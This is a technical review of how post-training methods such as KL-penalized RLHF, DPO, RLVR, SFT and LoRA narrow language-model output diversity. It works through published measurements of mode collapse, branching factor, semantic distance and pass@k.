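In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under the usual settings, the target distribution is itself narrow. They call a target multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they find that common settings fail to produce such a target in two cases. When rewards vary and β is small, the exponential puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward answer. When correct answers all earn the same reward, their relative probabilities in the target are the same as in the reference model. In one of their simulations, one of two equally good answers was 15 times as likely as the other before training and remained so afterward, and no choice of β would have evened out the two probabilities.

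Training reduces variety among good answers only when their rewards differ. When the rewards are equal, any narrowness comes from the reference model, and training doesn't undo it. This is a limitation for someone who wants steadier answers, because if the reference model splits evenly between two correct answers with equal rewards, the optimal model will too.

Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. KL divergence is not symmetric, and some developers swap p and q. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives a different family of targets, but outputs with equal rewards still keep their original probability ratio. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leaves the factor exp((r(a) − r(b))/β) intact.

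Korbak and colleagues interpreted the same formula much more favorably, concluding that the KL penalty explains how RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof relies on p*(y) being nonzero wherever q(y) is. This is true, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never turn up in practice. The disagreement is about β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

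The penalty does encourage variety. −KL equals the entropy of p plus the average of log q(y), so the objective rewards both entropy and closeness to the reference model's likely text. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* that the optimum is the distribution closest to the reference model among all those with at least the same average reward. It is generally not the most varied of those distributions. On claim 1, probabilities of 0.12, 0.76 and 0.12 would earn the same average reward with an entropy of 0.72 instead of 0.69. Pan and colleagues propose an objective that selects the more varied distribution. It is one of several objectives that researchers have designed to preserve diversity.

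### How DPO relates to the same optimum

DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, starts from the tilted distribution and works backward. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + β log Z

Any language model therefore implies a set of rewards for which it would be the optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the next step, which is to insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt, β log Z cancels, and the loss is

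−log σ(β log(p(w)/q(w)) − β log(p(l)/q(l)))

where σ converts a difference in rewards into a probability that w wins. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents this as solving the RLHF problem without reinforcement learning. With unlimited preference data and a sufficiently flexible model, the two methods would reach the same probabilities, so everything above about ratios and entropy would hold for DPO too.

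With limited data, DPO and RLHF with a reward model can produce different results. Suppose the dataset contains each pair once, so that w always beats l. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the ratio of p(w) to p(l) grows, whatever the value of β, so the ratio is limited only by when training stops. A reward model fitted to the same pairs can also exaggerate the difference between w and l, but its scores are fixed by the time the language model trains on them, so the shift in probabilities has a definite limit. The DPO loss also depends only on the probability of w relative to l, so both can become less likely while answers that no rater saw become more likely.

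### What happens on the way to the optimum

Real training takes a limited number of steps and may stop well short of p*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading describes the point toward which training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The path training takes therefore matters as well as the point it converges toward.

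In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training usually ended far from the optimum. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. Because the rewards were equal, the two numbers would keep their base-model ratio at the optimum. Yet in all but one of the runs with the standard KL penalty, the trained model produced only one of them, usually "1", which the base model already preferred.

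A toy calculation suggests how training can shift probability between equally rewarded answers. Suppose a model with one adjustable score per answer, trained without a KL penalty, gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1. A small training step changes each score in proportion to p(y) × (r(y) − r̄), because the model samples likely answers more often and so reinforces them more often. Both correct answers start 0.1 above the average reward, but the first gains twice as much score because it is twice as likely. When the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01, the correct ones are at about 0.79 and 0.20. Their ratio has risen from 2:1 to about 4:1, whereas the tilt would have kept it at 2:1.

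A KL penalty counteracts this drift in proportion to β, so it has a weak effect at the small values in common use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing average reward itself creates the pressure toward collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers must tune the balance carefully.

If a training step changes each answer's score by a small amount s(y), entropy changes by about −Cov(log p, s). The earlier formula for dH/dλ is the special case in which s is proportional to the reward. Entropy therefore falls when training boosts answers that are already likely. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in RLVR. According to the summary in *PEAR* (2025), it found that updates systematically reduce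 entropy when they reinforce outputs with both a high probability and a high advantage, meaning a reward well above average. A capable model is right most of the time, so its likely outputs are usually the ones with a high advantage. Conversely, entropy should rise when an unlikely output has the high advantage.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severely entropy collapsed under RLVR, the less closely the models' confidence matched their accuracy, so low entropy after such training does not mean that the model's confidence is justified.

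Training on some prompts can also make a model more confident on others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, traces this to the feature vector, the list of numbers a model computes from the text so far and uses to score the next token. When two texts have similar vectors, an update based on one also changes the scores for the other. Tomihari measured an average similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and even the lowest values were above zero. Tomihari proves that when the similarity is positive, one component of the update always raises the sampled token's score the most, whatever the other text is about. Rewarding "approve" on one claim would therefore make "approve" more likely on unrelated claims. The proof covers only that component, and the rest of the update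 can vary with context. It also assumes a positive reward, since a negative one would lower the sampled token's score.

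## How much narrower are the outputs of post-trained models?

Post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs in most of the models that researchers have measured, though in theory it can also spread probability out. Llama models, for example, have two to five times fewer effective choices per token after post-training than before. But these models had SFT as well as preference training, and the few comparisons of separate stages suggest that SFT causes much of the narrowing that people attribute to RLHF.

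### The mode-collapse debate

The debate began with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post by janus, the pseudonym of a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, often putting more than 99 percent of the probability on a single token. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

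The narrowing looked like more than the effect of a lower temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they moved away from the template. When janus edited an answer midway and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word. janus calls such endpoints attractors and found no corresponding ones in the base model, even at low temperatures. The effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python session that prints a random number, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did.

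The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes OpenAI's description of a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. OpenAI later explained that this method was SFT on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers had given the top rating, so the best-known example of mode collapse "due to RLHF" came from a model trained with SFT.

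Other researchers at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they report that this model did not have the strong preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model, davinci, did not have consistently higher entropy than the two trained models. Davinci also produced another of janus's examples, a story whose narrator keeps walking out, in six of ten attempts at a temperature of 0.3. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's, whereas SFT usually has no such penalty. When β is small, however, the penalty is weak, and the model can still become nearly certain of one output.

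Both posts rely on a handful of prompts. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, not davinci, and the reply then added code-davinci-002 to its comparison. The reply also acknowledges that GPT-4's technical report, released after the reply was written, showed lower entropy after RLHF.

One commenter objected that next-token entropy can fail to reflect the narrowing at all. OpenAI had once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model can have many options for each token and still always reach the same ending.

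*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured the diversity of sampled outputs by their shared word sequences and the similarity of their embeddings. According to Tomihari's summary, RLHF helped models handle inputs unlike their training data but could substantially reduce the diversity of their outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and of complete outputs differently. A finding about next-token entropy at one training stage therefore may not hold for complete outputs.

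### Base and post-trained Llama models

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor (the effective number of next tokens) in base and post-trained models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They sampled answers at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories, texts that had to avoid certain words, and prompts made of random tokens.

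The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the post-trained models. At the first few tokens, it fell from about 12 to about 1.2. If a model has 12 equally likely first tokens, two runs will start with the same token about 8 percent of the time. A branching factor of 1.2 could mean that one token has a probability of about 95.5 percent and another has the rest, so two runs agree 91 percent of the time. Smaller reductions also matter because they compound with each token. Halving the branching factor divides the effective number of 100-token answers by 2^100, or about 10^30.

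Post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. On each task it accounted for roughly 80 percent or more of the four factors' combined effect. More information in the prompt did not always narrow the outputs, and adding banned words sometimes widened them.

These figures describe post-training as a whole. Yang and colleagues use "aligned" for models that have had various kinds of instruction tuning and preference training, including an OLMo-2 model that had SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. The branching factor measures variation in wording rather than meaning, so a fall in it does not directly show how much less the content varies.

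### Why answers become more predictable as they go on

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. To test whether post-training causes this decline, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then fell again as the model added its own text.

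This happened in both base and post-trained models, except Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The decline therefore comes mostly from the model conditioning on its own earlier output. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

The same mechanism can make an agent less predictable in the middle of a task. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partial plan and one feedback message from the environment. The branching factor of the next step was higher when the message reported an event that ruined part of the plan than when everything had gone as expected. The effect was smaller in heavily post-trained models. An agent that behaves consistently in routine tests may thus vary more when something goes wrong, which is when its operator most needs to predict its behavior.

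Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have low branching factors, and the length of their answers does not fully explain this. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary Instruct models after the same number of tokens. The reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length, including near the start.

### A few words can narrow a base model

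Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model toward certain opening words, such as "Sure", after which even the base model would be predictable. To test this, they had the base Llama-3-70B generate the answers, but inserted one word from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability.

On a set of general instructions, most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly. On multiple-choice questions it dropped more slowly, but still considerably. A few words from a post-trained model can evidently make the rest of a base model's output more predictable.

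This does not establish that post-training works in the same way. The small model intervened where the large base model was least certain, so the design removed some of the points where outputs could vary most. The more informative result is that the base model needed little intervention after the opening. This suggests that a developer could get some of the consistency of a post-trained model by fixing the first words of the answer, though the experiment does not test whether the resulting answers agree in substance.

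### SFT, DPO and PPO compared

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of published checkpoints from several training stages of OLMo-2, an open model family, on story writing with 11 plots. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO lowered it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for SFT. The stage that narrows outputs most can therefore differ even within one model family.

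A separate set of public checkpoints, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, allows a comparison that includes PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

| Checkpoint | Branching factor on story writing |
|---|---|
| Before SFT | 4.05 |
| After SFT | 2.35 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.17 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.17 |

SFT accounts for 1.70 of the total fall of 1.88, so a developer who left out the PPO stage would have kept about 90 percent of the reduction. PPO's contribution is still large over a long text. After SFT has divided the effective number of 100-token stories by more than 10^23, PPO's drop from 2.35 to 2.17 divides it by about another 2,900.

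Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs, kept outputs more varied than DPO or PPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh outputs expose the model to options that a fixed dataset would miss. This can't be the whole explanation, since PPO also trains on fresh outputs and narrowed the model about as much as ordinary DPO did. The checkpoints come from one recipe and one task, so DPO and PPO may not have such similar effects elsewhere.

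### What reinforcement learning adds after SFT

Tomihari tracked the narrowing during reinforcement learning. Starting from a Pythia-2.8B model that had already had SFT, Tomihari trained it with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The rewards came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. With each pass through the data, the entropy of the first token fell, and sampled answers became more alike in meaning and style.

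To find out where this happened, Tomihari split the training data by reward and ran one pass of reinforcement learning. The average first-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Tomihari concludes that the model became more confident mainly on high-reward samples. That is plausible, but the comparison is between two groups after training. Prompts that earn high rewards may have obvious answers, and so may have had low entropy before training. Entropy also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.28.

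Tomihari drew N answers from each model and kept only the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the SFT model approached the performance of the model that had also had reinforcement learning, but did not fully match it in the range tested. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the model partly by narrowing its outputs toward good answers that the SFT model already gave occasionally. This makes the model more reliable for a user who asks only once, provided the reward model is right about which answers are good.

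### Passages that return in every answer

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled base and post-trained models 100 times on each of 80 short prompts to see which parts of the answers stayed the same. They call all the post-trained models RLHF models and do not separate the effect of RLHF from that of earlier training stages.

For a fair comparison, the base model's sampling was restricted more tightly, so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short word sequences. Even so, the post-trained models repeated much longer passages. On average, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive units of text) appeared in 60 percent of their answers to a prompt.

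Li and colleagues then aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They looked for passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same position in at least 20 percent of the answers. These "anchor spans" appeared in the same order across answers, with freer text between them. Nearly all of the post-trained model's answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript, for instance, had the same outline. The base model's answers had no such structure. The post-trained model's answers overlapped most at the beginning and end, much like the attractors in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, where an edited answer diverged and then returned.

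The post-trained models were narrow mainly on text they had generated themselves. On its own text, a post-trained model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, it gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base model did. A developer who measures entropy only on reference texts could therefore conclude that post-training had not narrowed the model.

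Li and colleagues propose that models use anchor spans as a blueprint for planning long answers. They found that a simple classifier could predict upcoming tokens better from a post-trained model's internal state than from a base model's. This is weak evidence of planning, because repetitive text is easier to predict even if the model didn't plan it. Anchor spans also don't guarantee a consistent decision, because the decision may appear in the text between them, which varies more.

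### Are the results steadier too?

Yang and colleagues used 200 science and mathematics questions to test whether narrower models also give more consistent results. The default settings were a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 90 percent, and the loosest were a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded.

| Model | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, loosest | Relative drop | Standard deviation of single-answer accuracy, default |
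|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

At each size, the post-trained models lost less accuracy than the base model when sampling became more random. But Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that aligned models typically vary by less than 10 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8 percent of its accuracy, slightly more than the much larger base model Llama-3-70B did. Temperature therefore still matters for users of small post-trained models.

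The two 70-billion-parameter models are the most useful to compare because they were almost equally accurate at the default settings. The Instruct version's standard deviation was about 40 percent lower, but its branching factor was only slightly lower (1.28 versus 1.31). These standard deviations must describe variation on individual questions, because random sampling on 200 independent questions could give the overall accuracy a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points.

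Both models were wrong about 22 percent of the time, so if the Instruct version has less variance, it must have more squared bias. That would mean more of its errors recur from one run to the next, and taking the most common of several answers will not correct an error that recurs most of the time.

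## Which training stage removes the variation, and how much of it was error?

In the open Olmo 3 family, SFT removed more of the variation than DPO or reinforcement learning, but each stage's share depended on the training before it. Part of the lost variation was error, but correct answers also became more alike on most of the tasks where correctness could be checked.

### One base model, three routes

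Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 public Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six more, called RL-Zero, were trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics and story writing.

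The table shows the change in semantic distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Sampling settings don't explain these losses. All models ran at temperature 0.6, and switching the base model from its recommended settings to that temperature cut its semantic distance by only 11 percent.

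RL-Zero seems to remove the least variation, but it also improved the models much less, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61 percent right, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think.

### Two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early drop in the Think line to its training data. Its 2.3 million SFT examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model trained only on the outputs of two similar models learns a narrow range of answers.

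The Instruct line offers some support for this. Its SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, so its −38 combines two rounds with opposite effects. The first round removed 62 percent of the base model's distance, and the second, on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, restored 24 points. On TruthfulQA, the second round raised the distance from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. More SFT can therefore make a narrow model's answers more varied.

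But besides using a different number of teachers, the Instruct data left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling outside software. Nobody trained a version that changed only the number of teachers. The second round also narrowed the answers on two tasks, IFEval and WildBench. Karouzos and colleagues advise drawing SFT examples from several models, which is sensible for anyone who wants variety but still untested.

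DPO removed 23 percent in the Instruct line but only 4 percent in the Think line. The preference data differed somewhat, but Karouzos and colleagues think DPO removed less in the Think line mainly because little variation was left. Both lines ended at about a third of the base model's distance. If they are right, skipping the stage that removes the most variation would not necessarily preserve much of it, because a later stage might remove it instead.

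### Does the written reasoning cause the narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because their reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. They made the models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems, but on most tasks the answers stayed about as similar as before. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that removing the reasoning restores no diversity on any task.

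Their own summarization results don't fit the second half of that conclusion, because variation came back when the final Think model ran without reasoning. Its semantic distance roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, and on one it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, nearly the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. On that task, a judging model preferred them to reference summaries 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38.2 percent, so the extra variation may be mostly bad summaries.

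### Why this is not a test of RLHF

The last stage in both lines used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the +4 and −5 in the table are weak evidence about classical RLHF. They also come from one training run each, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

In the Think line, reinforcement learning without a penalty made answers slightly more varied in meaning on most tasks, though their wording became more uniform. The increase in variety of meaning is still notable because this kind of training can easily concentrate probability on answers that are already likely. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without a penalty the model could again produce answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed, but they had no run with a penalty for comparison.

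In the Instruct line on GSM8K, DPO added 21 percent of the base model's distance and reinforcement learning then removed 37 percent, the largest loss from reinforcement learning on any task in the Think and Instruct lines. Accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent during reinforcement learning.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Answers become more alike when a model stops making varied mistakes, which nobody will miss. They also become more alike when it drops some of its correct answers. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance twice, once among all 16 answers (D_a) and once among the correct ones only (D_c). The share of the narrowing that persists among correct answers is then

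share = (fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a)

On GSM8K, for example, D_a fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, and D_c fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The fall in D_c (0.085) is 70 percent of the fall in D_a (0.121). The other 30 percent of the fall in D_a came from the disappearance of errors.

The shares that Karouzos and colleagues state in their text are lower than the ones this formula gives when applied to their published scores.

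| Task | Share stated | Share calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

The order of the tasks is the same in both columns, but the explanation for MBPP differs. Most of the narrowing came from a drop in incorrect programs according to the stated share, but from reduced variation among working programs according to the calculated share. Program structure supports the calculated share, since the average structural distance between working MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the Think model. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

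The HumanEval share is based on very little data. The calculation needs at least two correct answers to the same problem, and the base model rarely produced them. Its accuracy is 1.6 percent in one of the study's tables and 18 percent in another. The few problems it solved were probably easy, and correct programs for easy problems tend to look alike anyway.

How much a lost alternative matters also depends on the task. All correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same result, so the model lost other ways of reaching it or writing it down, which makes no difference to someone who only needs the result. On IFEval, the lost alternatives were different texts that all followed the instructions.

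### What voting can recover

If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, taking the most common of several answers will remove many of them. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0 percent on a single attempt to 80.4 percent, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points.

The researchers say the gain was small because 16 nearly identical correct answers provide no independent information. A simpler explanation is that the Think model had almost no room to improve. It was already right 93 percent of the time, and every model in the study solved between 94 and 97 percent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

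A fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49 percent right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the Think model. Voting benefits from variety among the wrong answers. A model that is right 40 percent of the time wins the vote if its errors are spread over six answers at 10 percent each, but loses if they all fall on one answer at 60 percent. Variety among the correct answers can't itself cause the larger gain, because a vote counts every correct solution as the same answer.

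On TruthfulQA, where the most frequent answer is often a misconception, voting lowered accuracy from 10.0 to 8.6 percent for the base model, from 8.6 to 6.9 for the Think model and from 8.1 to 8.0 for the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues write that narrowing amplifies the error in such cases. Yet the base model, whose answers varied by far the most, lost almost as much as Think and more than Instruct, so the misconceptions were evidently already dominant before post-training.

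### More consistent on questions the model cannot answer

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers more consistent on questions it nearly always gets wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested two small Qwen models on mathematics problems before and after RLVR. They sampled 256 answers to each question, grouped them by final result and calculated the entropy over the groups, so differences in wording did not count as variation.

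Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model had never or almost never solved. Accuracy on those questions hardly improved, so the model became more consistent on them mainly by settling on wrong answers. An operator who repeats a question and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign would get fewer warnings after this training, including on questions the model still gets wrong.

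A likely cause is that the training algorithm learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong. If the base model solves a question twice in 256 attempts, about 6 percent of groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, compared with about 98 percent for a question it solves 100 times in 256. The easier questions therefore supply nearly all the updates, and those updates also change the model's answers to the hard ones.

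Kim and colleagues go further and argue that RLVR improves performance on easier questions at the expense of the hardest. Their evidence for harm is weaker. Among test questions that the smaller base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, 17 percent were never solved after training, but 22 percent moved up to a higher success rate. Some apparent losses would also occur by chance. An unchanged model has about a 13 percent chance of failing all of its next 256 attempts at a question with a true success rate of 2 in 256.

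### Does reinforcement learning only make existing answers more frequent?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute over this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Kim and colleagues' summary, RLVR made a correct answer more likely on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solved as many problems as the trained one. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable by making solutions it could already find more likely, without adding new ones.

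The later measurements are mixed. In the table, the Qwen figures compare the base model with the RLVR model on the test set. The Olmo 3 figures compare the Instruct model before and after its reinforcement learning stage.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mixed mathematics | 60.6% → 74.2% | 97.2% → 97.0% (k = 256) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mixed mathematics | 54.9% → 63.6% | 95.8% → 95.8% (k = 256) |
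| Olmo 3 Instruct, algebra | 51.4% → 70.8% | 81.6% → 81.2% (k = 16) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, geometry | 23.0% → 42.6% | 54.9% → 63.3% (k = 16) |

The first three rows are what Yue and colleagues would predict. However, the two Qwen models had little room to improve their pass@256, because the base versions already solved at least 95 percent of the problems. With 256 attempts, a check of the final result also counts lucky guesses as correct.

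In the 2026 results from Karouzos and colleagues, pass@16 on geometry rose by more than 8 points instead of falling. The six RL-Zero models also had a higher pass@16 than the base model on both algebra and geometry, although their single-attempt accuracy was about the same. One would expect the opposite if training only made the base model's most likely answers even more likely. But the claim by Yue and colleagues is about large numbers of attempts, and the base model might catch up with more than 16.

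Kim and colleagues also offer evidence that reinforcement learning changes the solutions themselves. Fine-tuning the smaller base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. Fine-tuning it instead on the RLVR model's correct answers raised accuracy to 74.2 percent, almost matching the RLVR model's 74.8. They conclude that RLVR produced good answers that were not in the base model's output distribution.

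That conclusion is too strong. The base model's correct answers are about as varied as its answers overall, so training it to imitate them narrows its output very little. The RLVR model's answers already concentrate on a method that works, and a model trained to imitate them learns to favor that method too. The base model may already have produced such solutions, but too rarely for them to dominate a sample of eight.

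A different training algorithm might preserve more variation. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a method called ROVER in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*. For each possible next token, ROVER estimates how likely a random continuation is to end in a correct answer, then gives tokens with higher estimates a higher probability. In a toy problem with four correct sequences, a standard learning method always produced the same one, while ROVER produced all four. On competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper reports gains of 8.2 points in pass@1 and 16.8 in pass@256.

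Those gains are relative to other reinforcement learning methods, so the second gain could partly be variety that the other methods had removed. The paper also reports that ROVER found strategies absent from the base model, which is more relevant to the dispute. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "absent" can only mean too rare to appear in the samples. Kim and colleagues used a threshold of no success in 256 attempts, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate below about 1.2 percent.

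Much of the disagreement is about what counts as learning something new. If training raises the probability of a correct solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3, one side can say that the model could already produce the solution, and the other that it has learned to solve the problem. Either way, a user who asks once is far more likely to get a correct solution.

The same pattern can occur without reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues used SFT to train the small model on a stronger model's solutions to problems the small model could already sometimes solve. Accuracy rose from 60 to 68 percent, but the advantage over the base model disappeared with many attempts. A public version of the model, fine-tuned on 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, did solve more problems than the base model. Its pass@256 on a 2025 competition was 70.0 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the base model. The researchers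 attribute this gain to new knowledge in DeepSeek-R1's answers, but this version also had far more training data.

### More usable answers, but more alike

One objection to the idea of collapse is that it counts useless outputs as variety. A base model that writes 32 programs, most of which crash, will score well on many measures of diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only variety among acceptable outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on all test inputs, and two valid programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same results.

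Preference-trained models scored higher on this measure, called effective semantic diversity, than SFT-only models, and both scored higher than base models. A second test on 100 story prompts, with a language model judging quality and similarity, gave the same ranking. The comparison included Llama 2 chat models trained with PPO, which are closer to classical RLHF than anything in the Olmo 3 study, but also models trained with DPO and with verifiable rewards.

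Karouzos and colleagues cite this as evidence that preference-trained models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models did. The preference-trained models scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked.

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work, and those 10 do 8 different things. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 25 work, and those 25 do 12 different things. The second model offers more distinct working programs to choose from, but two of its working programs picked at random are more likely to do the same thing.

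The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's formula counts a working program and a crashing one as different in meaning. If half of a model's programs crashed and the rest all did the same thing, about half of all pairs would count as different. The comparison among valid programs avoids this problem, and it is the one that shows narrowing.

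## What does a LoRA adapter change in the output distribution?

A LoRA adapter can make a model's outputs more or less varied. The low rank restricts which weight changes are possible, and the training examples and objective determine which of those changes the adapter learns. LoRA often preserves more of the original model's variety than full fine-tuning does, but it does not limit how much the output probabilities can change.

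### One pattern of score changes is enough

Consider an adapter on the network's last matrix, which turns h, the feature vector of the text so far, into one score per token. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Leaving out the scaling constant, the adapter changes the scores by

Δz = (a · h) b

The column b is the same for every request, and only the multiplier a · h depends on the text. A rank-one adapter on this matrix can therefore change the scores in only one pattern, applied strongly, weakly or in reverse. A rank-16 adapter can combine 16 patterns, which is still very few for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

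Suppose the pattern for the insurance model is +1 for "approve", 0 for "refer" and −1 for "reject". The original scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1.

| Multiplier | Scores | approve | refer | reject | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 1, −2 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 91% |
| 0 (original model) | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
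| −5 | −3, 1, 5 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 96% |

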